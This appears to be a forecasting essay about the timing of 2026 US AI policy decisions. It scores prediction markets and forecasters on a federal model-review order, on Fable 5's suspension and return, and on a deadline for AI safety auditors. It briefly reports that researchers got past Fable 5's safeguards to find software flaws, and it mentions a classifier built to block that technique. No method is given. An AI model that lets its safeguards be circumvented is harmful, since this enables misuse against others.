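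Almost nobody had bet at 94 cents. People had traded $62,100 on this contract by 4 June, but $61,100 of that was in the previous 24 hours, so they had traded only about $1,000 by the morning of 3 June. On 31 May, two days before the signing, the price twice dropped by more than 50 cents within an hour, which suggests that there were very few offers to buy or sell. Polymarket Explorer lists trades from around 3 June at 25 and 26 cents, many of them for about a dollar.

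Traders could argue for either Yes or No. The order directs officials to create a process for examining "covered frontier models" before release, and the contract's rules did not require the review to be mandatory. But the order imposes no licensing, pre-clearance or permit, and companies choose whether to take part, so a trader betting on No could argue that a government with no say over a release is not reviewing it. Traders moved toward No, and a copy of Polymarket's page from mid-June, *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026), shows the contract at 27 cents after $137,000 of trading.

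The contract probably resolved No, although nobody seems to have reported the result. Around 29 June, Orrery listed a contract with a 31 July deadline on the same question at 59 cents. If the June order had counted, that contract should have been worth about $1. Only $524 had been traded on it, so its price is a poor guide to the chance of another order.

Orrery had automatically rated the June contract's resolution risk as "low", with no obvious warning signs. The rating is based on data about the contract and cannot detect a disagreement over what "review" means. To spot one, a forecaster has to compare the rules with the leaked plan. Officials had said on 9 May that the order would be voluntary, so the dispute was foreseeable more than three weeks before the signing.

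How well Kalshi's traders did also depends on the wording. Kalshi's rules required an executive action establishing or directing a federal review process before public release, so the same dispute could arise there. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the two contracts whose deadlines have passed.

| Contract | Price on 9 May | Score if the June order counts | Score if it does not |
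|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 June | 18% | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Before 1 July | 38% | 0.384 | 0.144 |
| Mean | – | 0.208 | 0.088 |

Octagon AI published its own model's forecasts for these two contracts, 19.3% and 36.5%, beside Kalshi's prices. The model's mean score is 0.220 if the order counts and 0.085 if it does not. Switching from the market to the model changes the score by about 0.01 at most, so the choice of forecaster matters less than whether the order counts, which changes the score by at least 0.12.

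The press report of 4 May looks better with hindsight than the text of the signed order alone would suggest. By late June the government was deciding case by case which models companies could release, though not through the order. On 26 June it allowed OpenAI to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6, as Axios' *Scoop* reported, and the company publicly objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming normal.

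### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5's return was easier to define, because customers either had access or did not. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected partners. The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after their release.

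Traders at first expected a quick return. On 15 June, Polymarket's prices gave an 8.5% chance of a return that day, 59.5% by 22 June and 78.5% by 1 July, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026). These prices put the median at about 21 June, ten days too early. A day later, CNBC's *Prediction market traders speculate Anthropic will restore access quickly to AI model* reported that Kalshi's traders gave a 58% chance of a return before 1 July. Around 17 June, Kalshi published prices of 57% before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. Assuming a constant hazard rate up to 1 July, these put the median at 28 June, three days too early.

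Officials talked about conditions rather than dates. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) recounts that in mid-June the administration wanted safeguards close to "jailbreak-proof", a term for safeguards that no prompt can get around. Security experts considered that impossible, and the administration conceded this on 18 June. In an interview reported on 19 June, Trump said that Anthropic might have threatened national security a week earlier but no longer did. He also said he was not sure he still needed to act against the company.

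The president was right about the direction, and he had the power to make it happen. But he had not said when the order would end, and it stayed in force for another 11 days. His promise in December 2025 to sign the order on state AI laws "this week" had been much more useful to forecasters because it included a timeframe.

Kalshi's price for a return before 1 July then fell from 57% around 17 June to 36% on 23 June. The passing of time, rather than a loss of confidence, explains almost all of this fall. If nothing else changes, six days without a return should lower a 57% chance to 38%. The table makes the same adjustment for the later contracts.

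| Fable 5 back | Price around 17 June | Expected on 23 June from time alone | Actual price on 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July | 57% | 38% | 36% |
| Before 10 July | 67% | 53% | 55% |
| Before 17 July | 75% | 64% | 74% |

So that week's news, including Trump's interview, made traders more confident of a return by the middle of July but did not make them expect one in June. The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate until 1 July, but the price moved a lot in that period, for example from 49 to 69 cents on 18 June.

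Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic restore Fable 5 access for US customers?* (2026) gives other reasons for the fall, including that Anthropic ended a period of free use after restoring access on 18 June. Anthropic did not restore access that day, and the same page lists the model as still disabled on 23 June. A forecaster who believed this explanation would have thought the question was already settled.

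### A forecast built from four stories

On 18 June, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, published a median forecast of 12 July for the return. It moved the median to 7 July on 20 June, after Trump's interview, and to 9 July on 23 June. It gave a 29% chance of a return by 1 July. FutureSearch imagined four reasons for the government's order, estimated how likely each was, and forecast the return separately for each.

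| Reason for the order | Probability | Median return if true |
|---|---|---|
| Political leverage over Anthropic | 52% | 9 July |
| Fear that foreign adversaries would get access | 30% | 9 July |
| An honest mistake | 10% | 3 July |
| A dangerous capability | 8% | 18 September |

The four stories, weighted together, gave a median of about 10 July. A direct forecast, made without the stories, gave 2 July, one day after the actual return. FutureSearch put more weight on the stories because two weeks of friendlier talk had not produced a deal. That was reasonable at the time, and a single case cannot show that the direct method is better.

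The four-story method's median was only eight days out, but part of the reasoning behind it, about how the model would return, was more clearly wrong. FutureSearch expected Anthropic to start checking customers' nationality around 8 July, bring back American users, and leave foreign customers waiting for months. It gave foreign access about a 5% chance by 1 July. The government instead lifted the whole order, and Fable 5 came back for everyone on the same day, so the 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

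FutureSearch later judged three of its four main calls a success and named foreign access as the clear miss. It sells forecasts, so it has an interest in grading itself kindly, but it left the original forecast online with its mistakes. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket avoided the foreign access error only because their contracts were about US customers.

### A price that was right for a day

Late on 24 June, Polymarket's contract for a return by 1 July stood at 65 cents, up 37 cents in a day, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*. The 26 June contract had fallen slightly, to 25 cents, and the year-end contract had risen by about 10 cents, to 96. The ratio of the 1 July price to the year-end price rose from about a third to about two thirds. A leak about timing should produce this pattern, and 1 July turned out to be the right date.

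However, by the evening of 25 June the 1 July price was back at about 30 cents, and FutureSearch describes the spike as thin. An insider who knew the date would have had good reason to keep buying, since a contract bought at 30 cents paid a dollar six days later. The buyer may have had a hunch, or heard a hopeful rumour and then a less hopeful one.

The same set of contracts also shows how a stale price can mislead. The contract for 30 June stood at 41 cents, but only $40 had been traded on it, against $134,000 on the one for 1 July. The gap between the two prices mostly reflects the outdated 30 June price, so it doesn't show that traders saw a 24% chance of a return on 1 July itself.

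### The report of 27 June

On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company the same day that its work with the government had produced "significant progress". On 27 June Axios reported that insiders expected the limits on Fable 5 to end "as soon as this coming week". A second source said Anthropic expected to restore access soon.

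The government lifted the order on 30 June, three days after the report, and access returned on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, which satisfied the administration, though two weeks earlier it had wanted near-perfect protection.

The Axios report was useful because it gave a week for Fable 5's return and noted that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet approved it. It also called the outcome unpredictable. Lutnick's letter was an equally good sign that a deal was close, but it gave no date for Fable 5. The Axios report was less certain about the terms, including whether customers would face extra fees or identity checks. There were no new identity checks, but subscribers needed usage credits after 7 July.

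How traders reacted to the Axios report is harder to establish. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026) lists a Polymarket contract for a return by 3 July at 99 cents on 1 July, up about 75 cents in 24 hours. Orrery's record of the contract begins only on 30 June, and all of the contract's trading took place within those 24 hours, so the starting price is not evidence of what informed people believed or that traders had ignored Axios for three days.

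### Scoring the Fable 5 forecasts

Kalshi's ladder of 23 June is the best forecast to score because it has six deadlines and people had traded about $260,000 on its six contracts. That is 26 times as much as on Kalshi's three contracts for the review order on 9 May. The table compares the ladder with the forecasts from Octagon AI's own model.

| Fable 5 back | Kalshi | Model | Outcome | Kalshi's score | Model's score |
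|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 June | 20% | 8.8% | No | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Before 1 July | 36% | 16.9% | No | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Before 10 July | 55% | 28.9% | Yes | 0.203 | 0.506 |
| Before 17 July | 74% | 52.9% | Yes | 0.068 | 0.222 |
| Before 24 July | 82% | 74.0% | Yes | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Before 31 July | 82% | 74.0% | Yes | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Mean | – | – | – | 0.084 | 0.150 |

Kalshi's median forecast was about 7 July, six days after the actual return, and the model's was about 16 July, 15 days after the return. The model gave a lower chance of a return by every deadline, so it did better on the two deadlines that passed without a return and worse on the other four.

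All six rows depend on one date, so they are not six separate successes for the market. If Fable 5 had come back nine days later, on 10 July, the same forecasts would have given Kalshi a mean score of 0.101 and the model 0.079, and the model would have won. A delay of that length in the negotiation was quite possible, because two agencies still had to agree.

An even smaller change would have reversed the ranking of Kalshi's own prices. On the three contracts that appear in both ladders, the prices of 23 June have a better mean score (0.133) than those of about 17 June (0.165). If the government had finished a few hours sooner and access had returned one day earlier, on 30 June, the same older prices would have scored 0.119 and the newer ones 0.227.

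Kalshi's contract was for a return *before* 1 July and Polymarket's for one *by* 1 July, including the day itself. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so under their rules Polymarket's contract should have paid out and Kalshi's should not. CNBC and FutureSearch both quoted the two prices side by side as if they covered the same period. The score for FutureSearch's 29% forecast of a return "by July 1" also depends on whether the day itself counts. It is 0.50 if it does and 0.08 if it doesn't.

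### Who was closest, and how early

The table lists the forecasts of Fable 5's return in the order people made them. For the ladders, the expected return is the median date.

| Source | Date of forecast | Expected return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 15 June | 21 June | 10 days early |
| Kalshi | About 17 June | 28 June | 3 days early |
| FutureSearch | 18 June | 12 July | 11 days late |
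| Trump | 19 June | No date | – |
| FutureSearch | 20 June | 7 July | 6 days late |
| Kalshi | 23 June | 7 July | 6 days late |
| FutureSearch | 23 June | 9 July | 8 days late |
| Octagon AI's model | 23 June | 16 July | 15 days late |
| Insiders, to Axios | 27 June | The coming week | Correct |

Kalshi's traders came closest among the early forecasters, two weeks before the decision, but then moved away from the right date as nothing happened. This was reasonable, because someone who expects a decision around 28 June and hears nothing for six days should expect it later. The insiders were more precise, but they spoke only four days ahead, when the deal was nearly done. That left little time for a company that had already moved its work to another model.

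On the review order, the press gave the earliest warning and officials best described the content. Only the White House gave an exact date, which it then missed. On 9 May, Kalshi's traders gave the order about a one in five chance of arriving in June. Trump signed it that month, though it may not count under Kalshi's rules. Kalshi's ladder could not show whether traders doubted that Trump would sign or that the order would qualify.

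Prices were more useful for Fable 5, probably because customers could see whether the model was available, which left little room to argue over the outcome, and because far more people were willing to bet. But Anthropic was losing business every day and negotiating with officials who could end the order with a letter. Few agencies face that kind of pressure to publish a rule or a list of state laws, so Fable 5 is a poor guide to how fast they will act.

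Two cases are too few to rank the sources. If four equally good sources each forecast two decisions, the same source would come first on both a quarter of the time by luck. People also remember these two decisions because they drew headlines and betting. A less publicized decision, with one vague promise and no betting market, would give a forecaster much less to compare.

The government acted in both cases within a month of the first report or order, so the comparison favors anyone who forecast an early decision. It also can't show how often insiders promise a decision within a week and nothing happens.

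## How can a forecaster turn this evidence into a date?

A forecaster can turn this evidence into a probability for each date by fixing the question, finding similar past cases and adjusting for news about the case at hand. A new set of deadlines is a good test. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The method gives about a 21% chance that all six will have publicly confirmed auditors by 31 December, 47% by 31 January 2027 and 53% by 31 March. These probabilities, and those below for the same deadlines, are the author's illustration.

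### The steps in order

1. Write down what counts as arrival and who has to confirm it.
2. Choose a reference class by kind of task.
3. Draw an arrival curve from that class, including the chance that the decision never comes.
4. Adjust the curve for the official date, any leak and any market price.
5. Lower the remaining probability as time passes without a decision.

A forecaster can start with the kind of task, which has separated early decisions from late ones better than the subject has. Under AI orders issued since January 2025, the government finished, within 30 days of the deadline, all five tasks that needed nobody else's agreement but none of the three that states or companies could contest.

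Forecasters most easily go wrong at the fourth step, because the reference class may already reflect the news. In a class of met and missed deadlines, every case had an official date, so the existence of a date is no reason to raise the forecast. Something unusual about the date can justify raising it, such as a court's approval, a president who names the week, or an agency that will soon lose control of the rule. In a class of vague promises, a firm date would itself be a reason to raise the forecast.

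### Base rates from a handful of cases

Most classes of AI decisions have fewer than ten cases, and a raw share of 0% or 100% from five cases is far too confident. The usual remedy is a smoothed base rate:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Here n is the number of past cases, k is the number that arrived in time, and a and b are the numbers of imaginary successes and failures. Laplace's rule sets both a and b to 1, which is equivalent to starting by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

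A forecaster who knows a broader class can do better by choosing a and b to match it. Agencies met 47% of the deadlines that Congress set, so a should be 47% of a + b. The sum a + b determines how much the broader class counts. If rates in comparable classes have a mean m and a standard deviation s, then

a + b = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

The counts of congressional deadlines gave on-time shares from 11% to 53%, a standard deviation of nearly 20 points. With m at 0.47 and s at 0.20, a + b is 5.2, so a is about 2.5 and b about 2.8. Only one of the eight tasks under AI orders since January 2025 arrived on time. The forecast for the next one depends on the smoothing:

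| Method | Calculation | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 1 / 8 | 13% |
| Laplace's rule | (1 + 1) / (2 + 8) | 20% |
| Matched to congressional deadlines | (2.5 + 1) / (5.2 + 8) | 26% |

The three methods would nearly agree after 50 such tasks, but with eight, a forecaster should be suspicious of any conclusion that holds under only one of them.

### What a leak is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

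odds after the leak = odds before × (how often such leaks precede real decisions ÷ how often they precede abandoned ones)

Suppose an order has a 20% chance of being signed in the next three months, or odds of 0.25, and that drafts leak before 40% of the orders that presidents sign and 10% of those they abandon. If a draft leaks, the odds are multiplied by 4 and become 1, a 50% chance. Two days later, insiders tell a reporter that the order is on hold. If such reports precede 15% of signed orders and 45% of abandoned ones, the odds are divided by 3 and the chance falls to 25%. A forecaster could have been in roughly this position on 21 November 2025. Trump signed the order on state AI laws 20 days later, as should happen after about one in four such forecasts.

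The calculation depends only on how many times more common leaks are before real decisions than otherwise, so a forecaster can judge that ratio without knowing how many drafts leak. In the example, a ratio of 2 gives 33% and a ratio of 8 gives 67%. Since nobody has counted leaked orders that presidents abandoned, it is sensible to try several ratios and report the range.

A leak about timing changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. To allow for this, multiply the probability of each outcome by the chance of seeing the leak if that outcome is the true one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Here insiders report that a signing is close:

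| Outcome | Before the report | Chance of such a report | Product | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed within 30 days | 20% | 30% | 0.060 | 52% |
| Signed later | 30% | 10% | 0.030 | 26% |
| Never signed | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 22% |

These numbers are invented too. The chance of a signing at any time rises from 50% to 78%, and almost all the gain comes in the first month.

### Counting a report once

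Traders read the news, so a market price may already reflect a leak. Suppose a contract stands at 30 cents, a newspaper reports that an order is close, and the price rises to 45. If a forecaster thinks the report should double the odds, doubling the odds implied by the old price, from 0.43 to 0.86, gives a probability of 46%, close to the new price. Doubling the odds implied by the new price, from 0.82 to 1.64, gives 62% but counts the report twice.

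A forecaster who thinks the report deserves more weight than traders gave it needs to apply only the difference. The price move multiplied the odds by 0.82 / 0.43, or 1.9. If the forecaster thinks the report should multiply them by 4, the remaining factor is 4 / 1.9, or 2.1. Applying that to the odds implied by the new price gives a probability of 63%, the same as multiplying the old odds by 4. This takes some confidence, because it means betting that the traders misjudged a story they had all read.

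A forecaster can choose a starting price by comparing when the report came out with when the trades were made. If nobody has traded since the report, the price cannot reflect it. A price based on a few hundred dollars of trades deserves little weight either way. Any correction for the usual mispricing of political contracts should be made only once, before adjusting for the leak.

Several stories can also come from one insider. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the news site Semafor broke the story of the auditor deadline on 3 December, citing an administration official, and that the White House published the commitments that evening. Reuters and other outlets followed. A forecaster who treated each story as fresh evidence would have multiplied the odds several times for a single announcement.

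### What the companies promised on 3 December

Trump and the heads of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI, on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee that oversees the rest. It gave no dates. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed these with the companies in December:

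| Deadline | What each company is to do | Will outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if somebody announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if somebody announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
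| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Only if somebody announces it |

Under the White House statement, each company is to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord would have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether a company's controls work, which is a different job from monitoring the models. A research group that tests models before release would easily fit the September wording but fit the December wording less well.

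Nobody has defined who qualifies as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from strict rules, but is right about the gap, which makes the promise easier to keep. The companies also only have to hire auditors by 31 December, not finish an audit.

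Companies face few consequences for missing the date. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the government announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), from a smaller outlet, applied the words "will aim" to all the measures, but the Reuters report applies them only to the board meeting. That commitment is almost impossible to break, because a company that tried to hold the meeting and failed would still have met it.

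### What the companies already have

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have a head start because they have all let outside groups test their models, including Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have published less about such work. SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI, which was named in reports of the September signing. All six, counting xAI for SpaceX, published frameworks for managing severe AI risks in 2025 or earlier. The January deadline for minimum internal standards may therefore take little new work, but Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX could need a new contract for the auditor.

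These frameworks can also serve as a reference class. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish such frameworks before a summit in France in February 2025. Five of today's six companies signed then, again counting xAI for SpaceX, and Nvidia joined later. Four of those five had a framework by the French summit, but three of the four had published theirs before they signed. xAI had only a draft, and it took about six months to produce the revised version it had promised within three.

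This class is small, but it fits unusually well. It covers nearly the same companies and a similar promise, a voluntary safety commitment with a date and no penalty. About the same share of the companies had a head start. OpenAI's existing work with outside testers should not raise the odds further, because the class already includes companies in that position.

### Probabilities for the auditors

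A forecaster first needs a precise question. Here, it resolves yes if each of the six companies has an outside auditor or evaluator for model safety and the company or the White House has publicly confirmed it by the date. An existing evaluator counts if the company presents it as filling that role.

For a single company, the smoothed chance of being on time is (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 71%. One late case is too few to estimate what happens after the deadline, so the estimates for later dates also include the five government tasks that needed nobody else's agreement, all of which arrived within 30 days. Nine of the ten combined cases arrived within a month, which gives a smoothed chance of (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 83%. The chance stays at 83% until the end of March because AI tasks have so far arrived either within three weeks of the deadline or more than six months after it.

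All six companies must act, so the date depends on the slowest. If each has a 71% chance of being on time and they act independently, the chance that all six are on time is 0.71⁶, or 13%. If they always move together, it is 71%. They share a deadline and pressure from a White House that wants a success, and none wants to be the one that failed, but they have different lawyers and different amounts of work. The midpoint, 42%, serves as an illustration. The same calculation gives 58% for January and March.

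The last input is the chance that the hiring is publicly confirmed in time. Governments like to announce good news, and both the Biden and Trump administrations did so within two days of deadlines in their AI orders. But 31 December falls in the holidays, and confirmation a few days later would be too late. The illustration assumes that, if all six have hired, the chance of confirmation is 50% by 31 December, 80% by 31 January and 90% by 31 March. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline, which should fall by about the middle of February. That gives the task force a reason to report results early in the year.

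| | 31 December | 31 January | 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company has hired | 71% | 83% | 83% |
| All six have hired | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| Confirmed by then, if all six have hired | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| All six have hired, and it is public | 21% | 47% | 53% |

The remaining 47% covers a later arrival, a promise that quietly lapses, and a case in which five companies comply and one doesn't.

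### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. If each company must name its auditor, the chance of confirmation drops to a guessed 20%, 50% and 60% on the three dates.

| Change | 31 December | 31 January | 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 47% | 53% |
| Confirmation may come after the date | 42% | 58% | 58% |
| Each company must name its auditor | 8% | 29% | 35% |
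| Existing evaluators don't count | 13% | 40% | 45% |
| Five of the six companies are enough | 29% | 63% | 71% |
| Companies act independently | 7% | 27% | 30% |
| Companies always move together | 36% | 67% | 75% |
| Class of government tasks only | 7% | 50% | 56% |

For 31 December, the wording of the question matters most, because the forecast ranges from 8% to 42% depending only on how and when somebody has to confirm the hiring. For the later dates, how closely the companies move together matters most, and five cases from 2025 are not enough to settle that. The choice of reference class changes the forecast a lot for the deadline itself but hardly at all for a month later, because agencies are often a few days late with tasks they can finish alone.

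A forecaster who can choose the question should avoid both problems by asking about one company at a time, or about the roadmap. The roadmap is the only one of the five commitments that companies have to carry out in public, so the forecast doesn't need to be lowered for the chance that a company acts without public confirmation. On that basis, the chance that all six companies announce a roadmap by 31 December is about 42%.

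### When nothing happens

Silence before the deadline is weak evidence of a delay, since people who promise something by the end of the month often do it in the last week. A forecaster who has heard nothing by 20 December should only slightly lower the probability of a decision by the end of the month.

After the deadline, the updating rule for arrival curves applies. If 31 December passes without confirmation, the chance that it comes by 31 January is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 33%, and the chance that it comes by 31 March is 41%. If January also passes without confirmation, the chance for the end of March falls to 11%. News about individual companies should replace this calculation. If five have announced auditors by 10 January, the forecast depends only on the sixth, and that company's own record matters more than the average of all six.

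### Do such methods beat the alternatives?

People are bad at predicting when they will finish their own work, and using past cases makes their predictions more accurate. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average but took 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given.

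Reference class forecasting replaces such estimates with the results of similar projects. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with the usual project management methods on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both time and cost. The method can still greatly underestimate costs. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes an early use on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners budgeted £320 million, but past rail projects suggested they would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The city eventually opened a shorter line on a changed route for £776 million.

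Governments often drop half-written rules, while builders rarely abandon half-built bridges, so evidence from political forecasting is more relevant here than evidence from building projects. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament less than an hour of training, which included the use of comparison classes. Over four years, the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

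Combining forecasts also helps. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 30 comparisons and found that averaging cut errors by 12.5% compared with the typical single forecast. With Brier scores, the gain is partly arithmetic, because an averaged forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores. For Fable 5's return, averaging Kalshi's prices of 23 June with the forecasts from Octagon AI's model gives a mean score of 0.110, against 0.084 for Kalshi and 0.150 for the model. That is better than the midpoint of the two scores, 0.117, but worse than Kalshi alone. Averaging is therefore most useful when nobody knows beforehand which source to trust, as was the case that week.

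AI forecasters have a short record on policy questions. In October 2025, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test with questions from prediction markets and data series. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored a better 0.081. The institute's trend line showed models catching up around late 2026, and today's models are much stronger than those it tested, so the gap may well have closed. But few of the test's questions concerned the timing of regulation.

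On the two US decisions of 2026, Octagon AI's model did about as well as Kalshi's traders on one and worse on the other, and its commentary got a basic fact about Fable 5 wrong. A forecaster who uses an AI system should check its facts before looking at its probability. If the market price was among the system's inputs, the forecaster should count the price and the system's probability as one source.

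### Can one president's choices break the base rate?

Some decisions depend on one person's mood on the day. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Trump called off a signing ceremony over doubts about the text and signed a similar order less than two weeks later. A critic would argue that no count of past deadlines could have predicted either act, and that averages across presidents don't describe any one president.

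As a small test, suppose someone had used the smoothed average of all earlier AI orders to forecast, on each signing day since January 2025, whether each task would arrive within 30 days of its deadline. The forecasts would have been 34% for the two tasks of January 2025, 45% for the July task, 53% for the four tasks of December and about 50% for the June 2026 framework. Their mean Brier score is 0.31, which is better than the 0.38 from expecting every task within 30 days but worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

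The base rate did better than taking the dates at face value but worse than an uninformed guess. Using only this president's earlier tasks gives 0.34, which is no better. The critic is right that these averages had little predictive value, but eight tasks from four orders are too few to reject the method. Three tasks in a single order accounted for much of the error.

A forecaster who had separated tasks calling for internal documents from tasks calling for contestable acts would have done far better. But that distinction comes from the same eight tasks, so the next orders will be its first fair test.

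The president's changes of mind may also be more regular than they look. He signed both of the AI orders that reports described as paused, one after 20 days and the other after 12. From two cases out of two, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that he will sign the next paused order within three weeks. Anyone can check this estimate the next time he postpones a signing.

His choices matter less for the auditors, because six companies have to act and he doesn't have to sign anything. He could still cancel the deadlines with one post or lose interest in them, and a loss of interest would be harder to notice. If the White House has not mentioned the accord by the end of January, a forecaster should lower the March figure by more than the updating rule requires.
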